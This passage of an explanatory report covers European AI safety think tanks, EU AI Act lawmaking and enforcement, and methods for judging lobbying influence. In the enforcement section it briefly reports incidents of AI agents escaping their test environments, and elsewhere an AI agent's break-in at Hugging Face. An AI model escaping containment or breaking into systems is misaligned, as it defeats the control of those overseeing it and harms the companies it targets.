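# AI safety think tanks in Europe: advocacy in Brussels and in national capitals, and what it changes

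## The organisations and the bodies they try to persuade

AI safety think tanks in Europe are research organisations that try to change how the European Union and national governments deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. A typical example of their work is an open letter that three of them, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, addressed in 2026 to the European Council, where the EU's heads of state or government meet. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

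The signatories wanted to change how strictly the EU enforces its rules for the most capable AI models. These rules are part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The signatories wanted the Commission not only to request information but also to take the later steps of evaluating models itself, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies declare about their models, such as computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. They asked the EU to support a Technology Stability Board, an international body that Canada has proposed.

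The addressees could not grant the first request themselves. The European Council sets the EU's political direction but passes no laws, and the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models, questions and investigates companies. But national leaders have a large say over the EU's long-term budget, and the AI Office had few people for the job. A few days before its new powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people.

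Enforcement had also started before the letter. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so the signatories were asking the Commission to follow up on requests it had already sent. On 6 November the AI Office put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, admitted that Brussels had learnt of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her admission is decent support for the signatories' point about verification. It is much harder to tell whether the letter influenced anyone.

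### Think tanks, campaign groups and digital rights groups

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including harm from misuse, accidents and loss of human control. A think tank is an organisation outside government that produces research to influence policy. A campaign group seeks policy change mainly through public and political pressure. A digital rights group defends privacy, equality and other fundamental rights where technology affects them.

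The organisations can all work directly with officials and legislators through meetings, memos, draft wording and seats in expert groups (the inside channel). They can also apply public pressure through open letters, the press, petitions and mass contact with legislators (the outside channel).

In practice, the line between research and advocacy is blurred. Blum (2026), in *Think tanks in Brussels*, a paper for the French government's planning office, describes think tanks as "fundamentally ambivalent organisations", halfway between research and political advocacy. About 700 think tanks appear in the EU's transparency register, the public list of organisations in contact with the Commission, and around a hundred of those are based in Brussels. Blum examines only some twenty, all in Brussels and with budgets above €500,000. This leaves out most AI safety organisations and, as Blum concedes,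 important players in the member states and beyond.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is a good example of this blurring. It does policy research, gives grants and runs public campaigns, while its EU team writes position papers and answers Commission consultations. It also publishes the newsletter in which Risto Uuk reported the open letter. The newsletter is a useful record of AI Act news, but Uuk takes part in the debate he covers. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites a position paper on how the law should define general-purpose AI, which Uuk co-wrote for the institute during the final negotiations on the Act.

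Think tanks and digital rights groups also share coalitions. In *Strength in small numbers*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes joining one coalition alongside Access Now, a digital rights group, and another whose launch at the European Parliament included a speaker from European Digital Rights. Its staff argue that a coalition is sometimes the only way to get into a particular meeting. They also think the "outside game" of campaigns and open letters has become somewhat less effective as Brussels has grown wary of new regulation. They may well be right, but the centre has an interest in this view because, by its own account, other groups come to it for help in persuading decision-makers.

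The two camps differ mostly in the harms they start from. Digital rights groups came to the AI Act out of concern about surveillance, discrimination and how automated systems treat individuals, while AI safety groups were concerned about what very capable models might do, or help someone else do. They can still want the same thing on a given amendment. When the EU reopened the Act in 2025, Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, whose signatories described themselves as defenders of fundamental rights and consumers, urged Parliament and the member states to protect the Act.

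### Who the main organisations are

| Organisation | Base | Main audience | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, EU team | Brussels; parent body in the United States | EU institutions | Position papers, consultation responses, newsletter |
| The Future Society | United States and Brussels | EU institutions | Policy research, expert advice, joint letters |
| Centre for Future Generations | Brussels | Commission and member states | Foresight studies, tracking of how EU technology laws work, coalitions |
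| Pour Demain | Switzerland, with work in Brussels | Swiss and EU policymakers | Policy proposals, briefings, joint letters |
| SaferAI | France | Regulators, standards bodies, AI companies | Risk-management research, company ratings, technical standards |
| CeSIA | France | French policymakers and the public | Teaching, newsletter, workshops |
| KIRA | Germany | German policymakers | Briefings and expert advice |
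| interface | Germany | German and EU policymakers | Policy analysis across technology |
| GovAI | United Kingdom | Governments, AI companies, researchers | Academic research, fellowships |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | United Kingdom | British government | Direct advice on extreme risks |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | United Kingdom | British and EU policymakers | Social research, legal and policy analysis |
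| ControlAI | United Kingdom | Legislators and the public | Campaigning, briefings for members of parliament |

ControlAI is the only campaign group in the strict sense. The Ada Lovelace Institute is closest to the digital rights tradition, since it studies how AI affects people and society. interface works on technology policy well beyond AI safety. In 2023, under its former name, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, it published a report by Maham and Küspert that divides the risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risk. Gstrein and colleagues base their own account of the risks on that report, which is one common way think-tank work spreads.

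CeSIA, the French Centre for AI Safety, is a small body that addresses different audiences. In early 2026 it co-organised a workshop on international red lines for AI alongside a summit in India, according to its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*. A few months later it wrote for lay readers about an AI agent's break-in at the company Hugging Face. That issue, *Attachez vos ceintures*, opens with the European safety standard for large aircraft, which requires any failure likely to destroy the plane to have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

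Older institutes with a general remit also write on AI, and they often have better-established access to policymakers. Blum places the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), founded in 1983, and the European Policy Centre, founded in 1996, among those that try to persuade the Commission. Their interest in AI is wider than safety and sometimes conflicts with it. The European Policy Centre's *Going beyond the AI Act* (Grossi, Torchio and Técourt, 2024) concentrated on competitiveness, including underfunding, missing skills and the departure of researchers. CEPS has proposed a single large European programme for trustworthy AI, in a paper that PubAffairs Bruxelles republished. It has also entered the debate on AI risks, which its *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (September 2026) describes as increasingly divisive.

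The Jacques Delors Institute has moved further towards AI safety. Its paper *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution by 2035* (Barichella, 2026) argues for regulation and limits that keep humans in control. Such institutes are potential allies for a small AI safety organisation, but they also compete with it for the same officials' time.

### How an EU law comes about

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament and the Council must then both agree to it. EU citizens elect the members of the Parliament directly. In the Council, ministers of the member states negotiate and vote, by a weighted majority for a law like the AI Act. The European Council in the opening example is a different body, which consists of the heads of state or government and does not legislate.

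Parliament and the Council each settle their own position before negotiating with each other. In Parliament, a committee does the detailed work under a rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and later leads the negotiations on it. In the Council, officials from the member states go through the proposal line by line before ambassadors and ministers see it, and the state that holds the six-month presidency runs the meetings. An organisation that wants to change the law can therefore approach the Commission officials who write the first draft, the rapporteur and the negotiators from other parties, or the ministries in 27 capitals.

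The trilogues come next. In these closed negotiations, Parliament, Council and Commission agree the final text, working from a long comparative table. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is a 228-page example from the talks on the AI Omnibus, the set of amendments to the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2026. It has columns for the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. By this stage the realistic outcomes are usually one of the existing wordings or something between them, so it is late to introduce an idea that no institution has put in its column. Although the talks are closed, vbw, a Bavarian business association, hosts a copy of the table on its website.

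The same amendments took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with more than three years for the original AI Act. The Commission proposed them on 19 November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments to the proposal on 26 March 2026 and replaced them on 16 June with the text it had since agreed with the Council. Final adoption followed on 29 June, and the signed regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July.

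Many details of a law are settled after it passes. The AI Act applies in every member state without a national law to transpose it, but the Commission fills in details through implementing rules, guidelines and templates, and European standards bodies write the technical standards. The public can comment on much of this work. In late 2026, the Commission was collecting views until 15 January 2027 on a template that certain users of high-risk systems must use to assess the effects on fundamental rights. An earlier draft set out how the AI Office would conduct enforcement proceedings, and the Future of Life Institute's Brussels team responded with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Responding is inexpensive and requires no contacts, but it means competing with everyone else who responds.

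### What governments decide themselves

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. So anyone who wants to change how a country's army or intelligence service uses AI has to persuade that country's government.

States also decide whether to have an AI security institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises government, and how much to spend on it. Britain, which has the best-known one, set aside £120 million for it in its November 2026 Budget, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. States can also launch diplomatic initiatives. Finland, an EU member, and Norway, a non-member, led a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed it and the EU backed it, according to Uuk (2026) in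 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

The AI Act required every member state to choose its own authorities to supervise the law on its territory by 2 August 2025. According to a Politico count cited in 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), sixteen member states had still not fully done so in November 2026. Six of them (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia and Hungary) had chosen no authority, and ten had made only provisional decisions. The count is second-hand, so the exact number deserves some caution, but the EU's legislators cite the same problem as one reason for postponing parts of the Act.

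Some goals require action by both the EU and national governments. The Centre for Future Generations addresses its proposals for preparing Europe for advanced AI to both the Commission and the member states, because it argues that neither could carry out all of them alone.

Britain left the EU in 2020 and Switzerland never joined, so neither has a vote on EU law and the AI Act is not part of their domestic law. The Act still binds British and Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Four of the organisations in the table are based in Britain and one in Switzerland. When they work in Brussels, they have no home government taking part in the negotiations.

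### What the AI Act contains

The AI Act has two main parts, and they follow different logics. The older part sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images.
- High risk: uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding on loans remain legal, but the system has to meet a long list of requirements.
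- Limited risk: transparency duties apply. Users must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark synthetic content.
- Minimal or no risk: the Act adds no obligations.

Gstrein and colleagues call the EU's AI Act a hybrid. Most of the text is product-safety law, with the single market as its main legal basis, and parts of it protect fundamental rights. Civil society groups and some academics criticised the Commission's proposal for leaning heavily towards product safety.

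The Act deals with general-purpose AI models separately because they have no single use to which this scheme could assign a risk level. It defines them as models that can perform many distinct tasks competently and that others can build into many different products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), every provider's basic duties are to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

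The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The 2024 text presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against attack and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Most of AI safety think tanks' work on the Act concerns these few articles. Providers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, a voluntary document in three chapters, or by other means.

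Supervision follows the same division. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most of the rest. Three further bodies advise or coordinate: the AI Board, which brings together the member states; the Scientific Panel of independent experts; and the Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society groups. In November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata. Its members were also considering AI agents as a subject for formal advice, so a seat gives an organisation a say in that advice.

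### From proposal to enforcement

In the timeline below, dates up to publication come from Gstrein and colleagues. Most of the dates when rules start to apply come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and general-purpose AI becomes a political subject |
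| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal after a 36-hour session |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | The text appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
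| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply; deadline for states to name their authorities |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers over general-purpose models; transparency rules start to apply |
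| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 6 November 2026 | It sends further questions on incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 13 November 2026 | EU leaders hold their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban starts to apply, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit |
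| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys |

The last two dates are the postponed ones. Under the original Act, most high-risk duties would have applied from August 2026. The legislators chose fixed dates instead of tying them to the completion of technical standards, so Legal 500 advises companies not to count on a further delay.

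The Dublin meeting shows some of what else competes for leaders' attention. They heard Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, on competitiveness, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, on the effects of AI on society, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). António Costa, the European Council's president, said public trust requires clear oversight, and he wants the EU to draw on its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards. But much of the discussion concerned investment and dependence on foreign suppliers. The Commission estimates that European independence in technology would need €500 billion of investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.

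## How to tell whether advocacy changed a decision

An organisation that asked for a rule and later finds it in the law will usually take some of the credit. Whether it deserves any is harder to establish than its supporters or its critics tend to assume. Four checks help to judge such a claim:

1. The organisation held its position before the decision.
2. The text moved towards that position.
3. There is a record of contact between the organisation and the people who decided.
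4. Rival explanations fail.

A dated position paper or consultation response is enough for the first check, which is whether an organisation supported a rule before it passed. The second check requires the text from before and after the change. For an EU law, the comparative tables from the trilogues contain both versions, if someone publishes them.

Lobby registers, expert-group membership lists and calendars contain evidence of contact between advocates and policymakers. Since 2019, members of the European Parliament in key positions, such as rapporteurs, have had to publish their meetings with lobby groups (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, 2023). But a meeting only gives an organisation the chance to make its case, so a high number of meetings proves little about its influence. An organisation may also have influence without a meeting,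 because an ally can pass its memo to a rapporteur.

The fourth check, ruling out other explanations, is the hard one. Officials may have planned the change all along, a bigger lobby may have wanted the same thing, or an event such as the release of ChatGPT may have shifted opinion generally. Nobody can rule out every alternative, but the claim that advocacy changed the decision becomes more credible as the plausible ones are ruled out.

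The open letter to the European Council asked for stricter enforcement of the AI Act, including fines. If the AI Office fines a company in 2027, the signatories could point to the letter's date and show that the regulator had moved from questions to penalties. But the letter went to national leaders, not to the AI Office, which had already started enforcement and could easily have imposed the fine anyway.

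### Measuring who got what they wanted

Preference attainment is a measure of how close a decision came to what an organisation wanted. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, put the idea in words: a group gains if a decision brings policy closer to its ideal than policy would have been without the decision, and loses if the decision moves policy further away. As a formula:

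gain = |goal − starting text| − |goal − final text|

The vertical bars mean that only the distance counts, not its direction. The method assumes that each group has a single ideal outcome and is equally dissatisfied with outcomes the same distance on either side of it.

In an invented example, AI laws are scored from 0 (no duties for developers) to 100 (the strictest duties anyone has proposed). The first draft of a law scores 0. A think tank wants 80 and lobbies hard, and the final law scores 50. The think tank's gain, measured as how much closer the law moved to its goal, is 80 − 30 = 50. A second group wanted 50 and did nothing, and its gain is also 50.

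| Invented group | Goal | Distance from first draft | Distance from law | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think tank | 80 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Group that did nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Campaign group | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Cautious association | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Industry association | 0 | 0 | 50 | −50 |

Every group with a goal of 50 or more gains exactly 50, whatever it did. The score depends on how far the text moved and where each group stood, not on who moved it. Expressing the gain as a share of what each group wanted makes the measure worse, because groups with modest goals then score higher. The think tank gets 62.5% and the idle group 100%.

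Influence is the difference between the law that passed and the law that would have passed without the organisation, and nobody can observe the second law. Without the think tank, the law might have stopped at 20, reached 50 anyway, or even reached 60 if the think tank's involvement had annoyed the rapporteur. The think tank's gain is 50 in all three cases.

Advocacy's apparent effect also depends on the starting point. Suppose strictness is scored from 0, meaning no law, to 100. There was no law before, the Commission proposed 70, and the final text scored 50. The industry association gained 20 points relative to the proposal but lost 50 relative to having no law. Both figures are correct, and an advocate can choose whichever suits the audience. Think tanks that defend an existing law against a weaker proposal have the same choice.

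Dür and colleagues concede that success may be luck, since bargaining between the institutions could produce the same outcomes without lobbying. They argue that luck alone should not produce a statistical link between success and the type of group. This is only partly convincing, because if citizen groups usually want more regulation and the Commission usually proposes it, those groups will appear successful even if they don't lobby.

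### Tracing decisions, asking insiders, comparing texts

Process tracing comes closest to the fourth check. A researcher uses documents and interviews to reconstruct a decision step by step and test what caused it. The researcher puts the drafts in order, finds the first one with the new wording and works out who had asked for it by then. The next step is to ask what else the record should contain if a given explanation is right.

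In the invented case, suppose that the stricter duties first appear in a rapporteur's draft in May, two months after the think tank sent her a memo. If the memo caused the change, her office should have received it, and her May draft should share unusual details with it that her earlier drafts lack, such as an odd threshold or a definition that nobody else used. A ministry paper from January with the same odd threshold would greatly weaken the claim that the memo caused the change.

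The typical error is to accept the first explanation that fits. People who advocated for a rule remember their own part best and are often the most willing to give interviews. Closed negotiations also leave gaps in the record that can be filled with plausible guesses. Even a careful reconstruction, such as researchers' reconstruction of the AI Act negotiations of late 2023, explains one decision and may not apply to the next.

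A quicker method is to ask insiders which organisations had influence. *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy* (De Bruycker and Colli, 2023) compares expert ratings of influence with preference attainment, a measure of whether groups got what they wanted. Groups whose position matched public opinion got what they wanted more often, but the experts did not rate them as significantly more influential. De Bruycker and Colli conclude that policymakers were responding to the public, and that these groups happened to be on the same side.

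Judging influence by reputation tends to confuse it with visibility. Insiders name the organisations they know, and a think tank that publishes a lot and often speaks at conferences will come to mind before one that sent a single good memo. In this survey, the experts also worked for interest groups active on the same issues, and only 17 of them answered on climate. Still, as De Bruycker and Colli point out, insiders can notice informal work that leaves no public trace.

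The remaining method is to look for an organisation's ideas or wording in what politicians later say or write. Suresh and colleagues did this for the European Parliament of 2014 to 2019. They collected 766,437 documents from the websites of business associations, trade unions, professional bodies and non-governmental organisations, and filtered them down to 48,970 English position papers from 2,558 organisations. They compared these with 51,432 plenary speeches and tens of thousands of amendments, and counted a link where a member's views resembled an organisation's on some issue.

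Nobody has a list of true links between lobbies and politicians, so Suresh and colleagues checked their method for finding such links against retweets and published meetings. The best version scored a respectable 0.77 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They stress that a match does not show that a lobby influenced a politician, and they published no links between named individuals and organisations because false matches could damage reputations.

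Similar wording doesn't prove that a think tank influenced a politician. Both may have read the same report, or the think tank may have copied the politician. Comparing wording can also miss influence. Suresh and colleagues left out amendments that delete whole articles or add new ones, because the language models they used to summarise amendments tended to invent content for them. A study with that restriction would have missed much of what AI safety groups wanted from the AI Act, because the Act at first had no articles on general-purpose models and these had to be added. Their filter for position papers was rarely wrong about what it kept, but it found only 39% of the position papers in a test sample.

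### What studies of EU lobbying find

Business does worse in Brussels than you would expect given its money, at least once the Commission has proposed a law. Dür and colleagues studied 1,043 non-state actors on 112 controversial issues in 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010. Outcomes tended to move towards what citizen groups wanted and away from what business wanted. They define citizen groups as organisations whose cause is not tied to their members' or supporters' jobs, which roughly describes AI safety groups too.

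Their explanation is that the Commission has little money to distribute, so it expands its role by regulating. It avoids proposals that are likely to fail, so most of its proposals become law in some form. Business usually prefers the existing situation and is left trying to limit its losses, while citizen groups have the Commission and often Parliament as allies. Business does better when few groups contest an issue, or when Parliament is not a full co-legislator.

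Think tanks have two reasons to be cautious about taking comfort from this. First, the study starts with the Commission's proposal, so it misses cases where business kept a subject off the agenda. Second, the advantage it describes goes to whoever wants the change that the Commission proposes. When the Commission proposes to loosen a law, as it did with the AI Omnibus, business should have that advantage, and citizen groups would be trying to limit their losses.

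Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen later made a milder claim in *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*. Using data on a large number of proposals and three case studies, they find that business is no more influential than other interests. They again emphasise the role of public institutions, which can help or block a lobby.

*Lobbying in the European Union* (Klüver, 2013) treats lobbying as an exchange in which the EU institutions give influence in return for information, citizen support and economic power. In this account, influence depends on how much of these a whole coalition on an issue can offer, rather than on what any single member has. The study covers 2,696 interest groups and 56 policy issues, and combines a computer analysis of consultation responses with a survey of interest groups and information from their websites and EU legislative databases. According to Dür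 and colleagues, Klüver found that the type of group makes no difference to success, the opposite of their own result. They attribute part of their study's advantage over hers to a finer measure and to taking into account what would have happened without a new law.

If Klüver is right, credit for a success often belongs to a coalition rather than a single think tank. Ten organisations may together have changed a text that none of them could have changed alone, and there may be no sensible way to divide the credit among them. A funder would then do better to ask what the coalition lacked before the think tank joined, such as technical knowledge or a contact in a particular ministry.

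De Bruycker and Colli's climate study is a later and much smaller test. They identified 157 groups active on six issues and could establish a clear position for 109 of them. These are the main results:

- Money went with success. Groups that spent at least €1 million a year on lobbying had a predicted 87% chance of getting what they wanted, against 71% for groups that spent up to €100,000.
- Public opinion mattered more. A position that 40% of EU citizens shared had a 34% chance of success, and one that 60% shared had an 85% chance.
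- Spending made a difference only when between 40% and 72% of the public agreed with the group. Below that range money did not help, and above it money was unnecessary.
- Groups that lobbied in a coalition did worse, other things being equal.

Klüver measures the combined strength of a coalition, while De Bruycker and Colli measure whether an individual group worked in one, so their coalition results can differ without contradicting each other. De Bruycker and Colli suggest that groups may join forces mainly when they fear losing, in which case the coalition is a response to trouble rather than the cause of it. This finding alone is not a good reason for an organisation to leave its coalitions.

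The percentages are also less reliable than they look. De Bruycker and Colli scored success as yes or no. On the five issues where the EU passed a relevant law, they counted every group that wanted stricter rules as a winner and every opponent as a loser, even if the opponents had greatly weakened the text. They themselves call the measure "a rather blunt tool." The study also covers only six issues, so a couple of unusual ones could shift the results considerably.

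Businesses were divided over climate rules according to who stood to gain. Renewable energy producers and makers of energy-saving technology wanted stricter rules, while oil, shale gas and farming interests opposed almost all of them. So a think tank that treats industry as a single opponent may overlook companies that would profit from the rule it wants.

In *Data Diplomacy*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, Lubinski (2024) applied preference attainment to the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data and its use. Interest groups did better when their positions matched public opinion. Neither their economic resources nor the amount of information they supplied was the main factor. But Lubinski measured information by counting words, so a long submission would count as more informative than a short one even if it said less.

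### What organisations wanted from EU rules on AI

For AI, there is good evidence of what organisations asked for at the start. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyses replies to the Commission's consultation of 20 February to 14 June 2020, about a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The consultation received 1,216 replies. Tallberg and colleagues removed 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. Companies and business associations sent about 40% of these.

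Respondents to the consultation answered some questions on a scale from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). Tallberg and colleagues averaged six of these answers into a score for concern about AI: whether it might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights, discriminate, act in ways nobody can explain, make compensation harder to obtain or be inaccurate. They based a score for strictness on six more answers, about mandatory requirements for training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, and liability and safety.

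| Type of respondent | Concern about AI (1–5) | Strictness wanted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

The figures are predictions from Tallberg and colleagues' statistical model. As they had expected, business was less worried and wanted laxer rules, and the gap is too large to be chance. But every group scored in the upper part of the scale. In 2020 the typical company that answered favoured binding requirements, and differed from the typical campaigner over how many there should be and how strict they should be.

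In its written comments, Thales, a French aerospace company, complained that the consultation seemed to emphasise concerns more than opportunities. PICUM, a Brussels organisation that works on the rights of undocumented migrants, worried in its comments about AI in policing and immigration control, and wanted an outside body to check compliance instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

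Technology companies did not differ clearly from other businesses. They seemed less concerned about AI, by about 0.4 points, but the evidence for this difference is weak. They scored 4.06 on strictness, against 4.22 for other businesses, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

A business's home country also mattered. Tallberg and colleagues used an index of commercial AI activity, such as start-ups and investment. A business's predicted concern fell from about 4.1 in countries with the weakest AI sectors to 3.8 in those with the strongest, and the strictness it wanted fell from 4.4 to 4.1. Business and other groups were therefore further apart in countries with strong AI companies, so advocates who lobby national governments can expect more organised disagreement there.

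Tallberg and colleagues measured organisations' preferences but did not compare them with the law that followed, so their figures cannot show which organisations got what they wanted or influenced the result. The answers are dated evidence for the first of the four checks, for any organisation that took part.

The answers are also an imperfect guide to later positions. A company can call human oversight "very important" on a form and still fight a particular clause that requires it. Tallberg and colleagues mention the roughly 150 executives who called for laxer rules after Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. None of the twelve questions dealt with general-purpose models. AI safety think tanks are not listed as a separate group either, and may have been counted among the academic institutions, the non-governmental organisations or the others.

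### Comparing the consultation with the final Act

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares replies to the same consultation with the law, a step that Tallberg and colleagues left out. Lake used 326 of the 440 position papers that organisations had attached to their replies. Lake applied fixed rules to pick out sentences with a policy claim, about 9% of the text in an average paper, and sort them by theme. Lake then grouped organisations with similar emphases and measured how closely each group's themes matched the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which set out its early ideas, and the final AI Act.

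The six resulting groups brought together organisations that are usually on different sides. The largest, which focused on standards, risk assessment and the design of supervision, included companies, universities, public authorities and non-governmental organisations. Its themes lost the least prominence between the White Paper and the Act. The themes of the groups that stressed innovation and the needs of industry lost the most, and those of the group that stressed fundamental rights came in between.

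Lake's explanation is that a law has to set out who must do what and who checks it, so a demand written as a duty or a procedure is more likely to survive than a broad appeal to ethics or competitiveness. Writing demands this way in position papers is sensible, and it fits the common practice of sending officials draft wording.

Lake's comparison is weaker evidence, because a law will always contain more about duties and supervision than a discussion paper. Organisations that wrote about those subjects would have looked more successful even if no official had read what they sent. Lake also compares only the first and last documents, so the comparison cannot show whether the emphasis changed in the Commission, in Parliament or in the Council. Lake claims similarity, not influence, and notes that establishing the cause would require process tracing.

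## Money, staff and access to officials

Lobby registers are the best public sources on the think tanks' money, staff and contacts with officials. The think tanks fill in their own entries, and each register has its own rules, so even correct figures are easy to misinterpret.

Since December 2024, more than 1,400 European Commission officials have been allowed to meet only lobbyists on the EU's transparency register and have had to publish those meetings, according to Kergueno's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026), an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU. In 2025, 4,112 organisations joined the register, compared with a few hundred in a typical year of the previous decade. Members of the European Parliament may still meet unregistered lobbyists.

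### Reading an entry: The Future Society

LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces the think tank's September 2024 entry in the EU lobbying register, with its finances for 2023. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, run LobbyFacts, which copies the official data, errors included, and keeps old versions that are no longer on the official site.

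The Future Society declared a total budget of €1,990,992 and named five donors:

| Donor | Contribution in 2023 | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
| Total | €1,921,000 | 96.5% |

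Since September 2021, organisations that represent no commercial interests have had to declare only their total budget, while companies declare what they spend on lobbying. The Future Society's €1.99 million is therefore its total budget, which paid for research, events and work outside Europe as well as lobbying. LobbyFacts wants every organisation to declare its lobbying costs, because otherwise nobody can properly compare a think tank with a company.

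The Future Society also stated in the entry that sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, provide 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue. That is hard to reconcile with the five donors' contributions, which leave less than 4% of the budget for anyone else. Budget and revenue may be different sums, or the sentence about sponsors may describe other years.

Donors' names don't always show whose money it is. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages funds for many individual donors, and the entry doesn't identify the owner of DALHAP Investments Limited. The €365,000 came from the Future of Life Institute, which lobbies on the AI Act, as does the recipient. Adding the two organisations' budgets together to estimate the size of the field would count that money twice. The funding also means that they are not entirely independent of each other when they support the same amendment.

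Staff figures are more useful for comparison. The Future Society declared four people: its executive director, its director for European AI governance, a senior associate and an analyst. One spent 75% of their time on EU policy, two spent 50% and one spent 25%, which adds up to the equivalent of two full-time staff. This total includes time spent on research and interviews as well as meetings with officials. None of the four had a pass for the European Parliament.

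LobbyFacts lists seven high-level Commission meetings for The Future Society, but the true number is probably six. Two entries show a meeting on 24 August 2022 with the same adviser on the same subject, strategic foresight. LobbyFacts warns that a meeting can appear twice when the Commission changes its data.

The other five meetings were about the AI Act. Three took place on 6 October, 23 November and 30 November 2023, in the nine weeks before negotiators reached their deal on 8 December. That is good access for an organisation with two full-time posts on EU policy. Werner Stengg, an adviser who worked in commissioners' private offices (their cabinets), attended four of the five.

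This list covers only commissioners, members of their cabinets and directors-general, the Commission's top civil servants. It leaves out the lower-ranking officials who draft the texts, as well as Parliament and the member states. LobbyFacts has included Commission officials with management functions since January 2025, so a think tank's total could rise after that date even if its access did not change.

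### The Future of Life Institute in two registers

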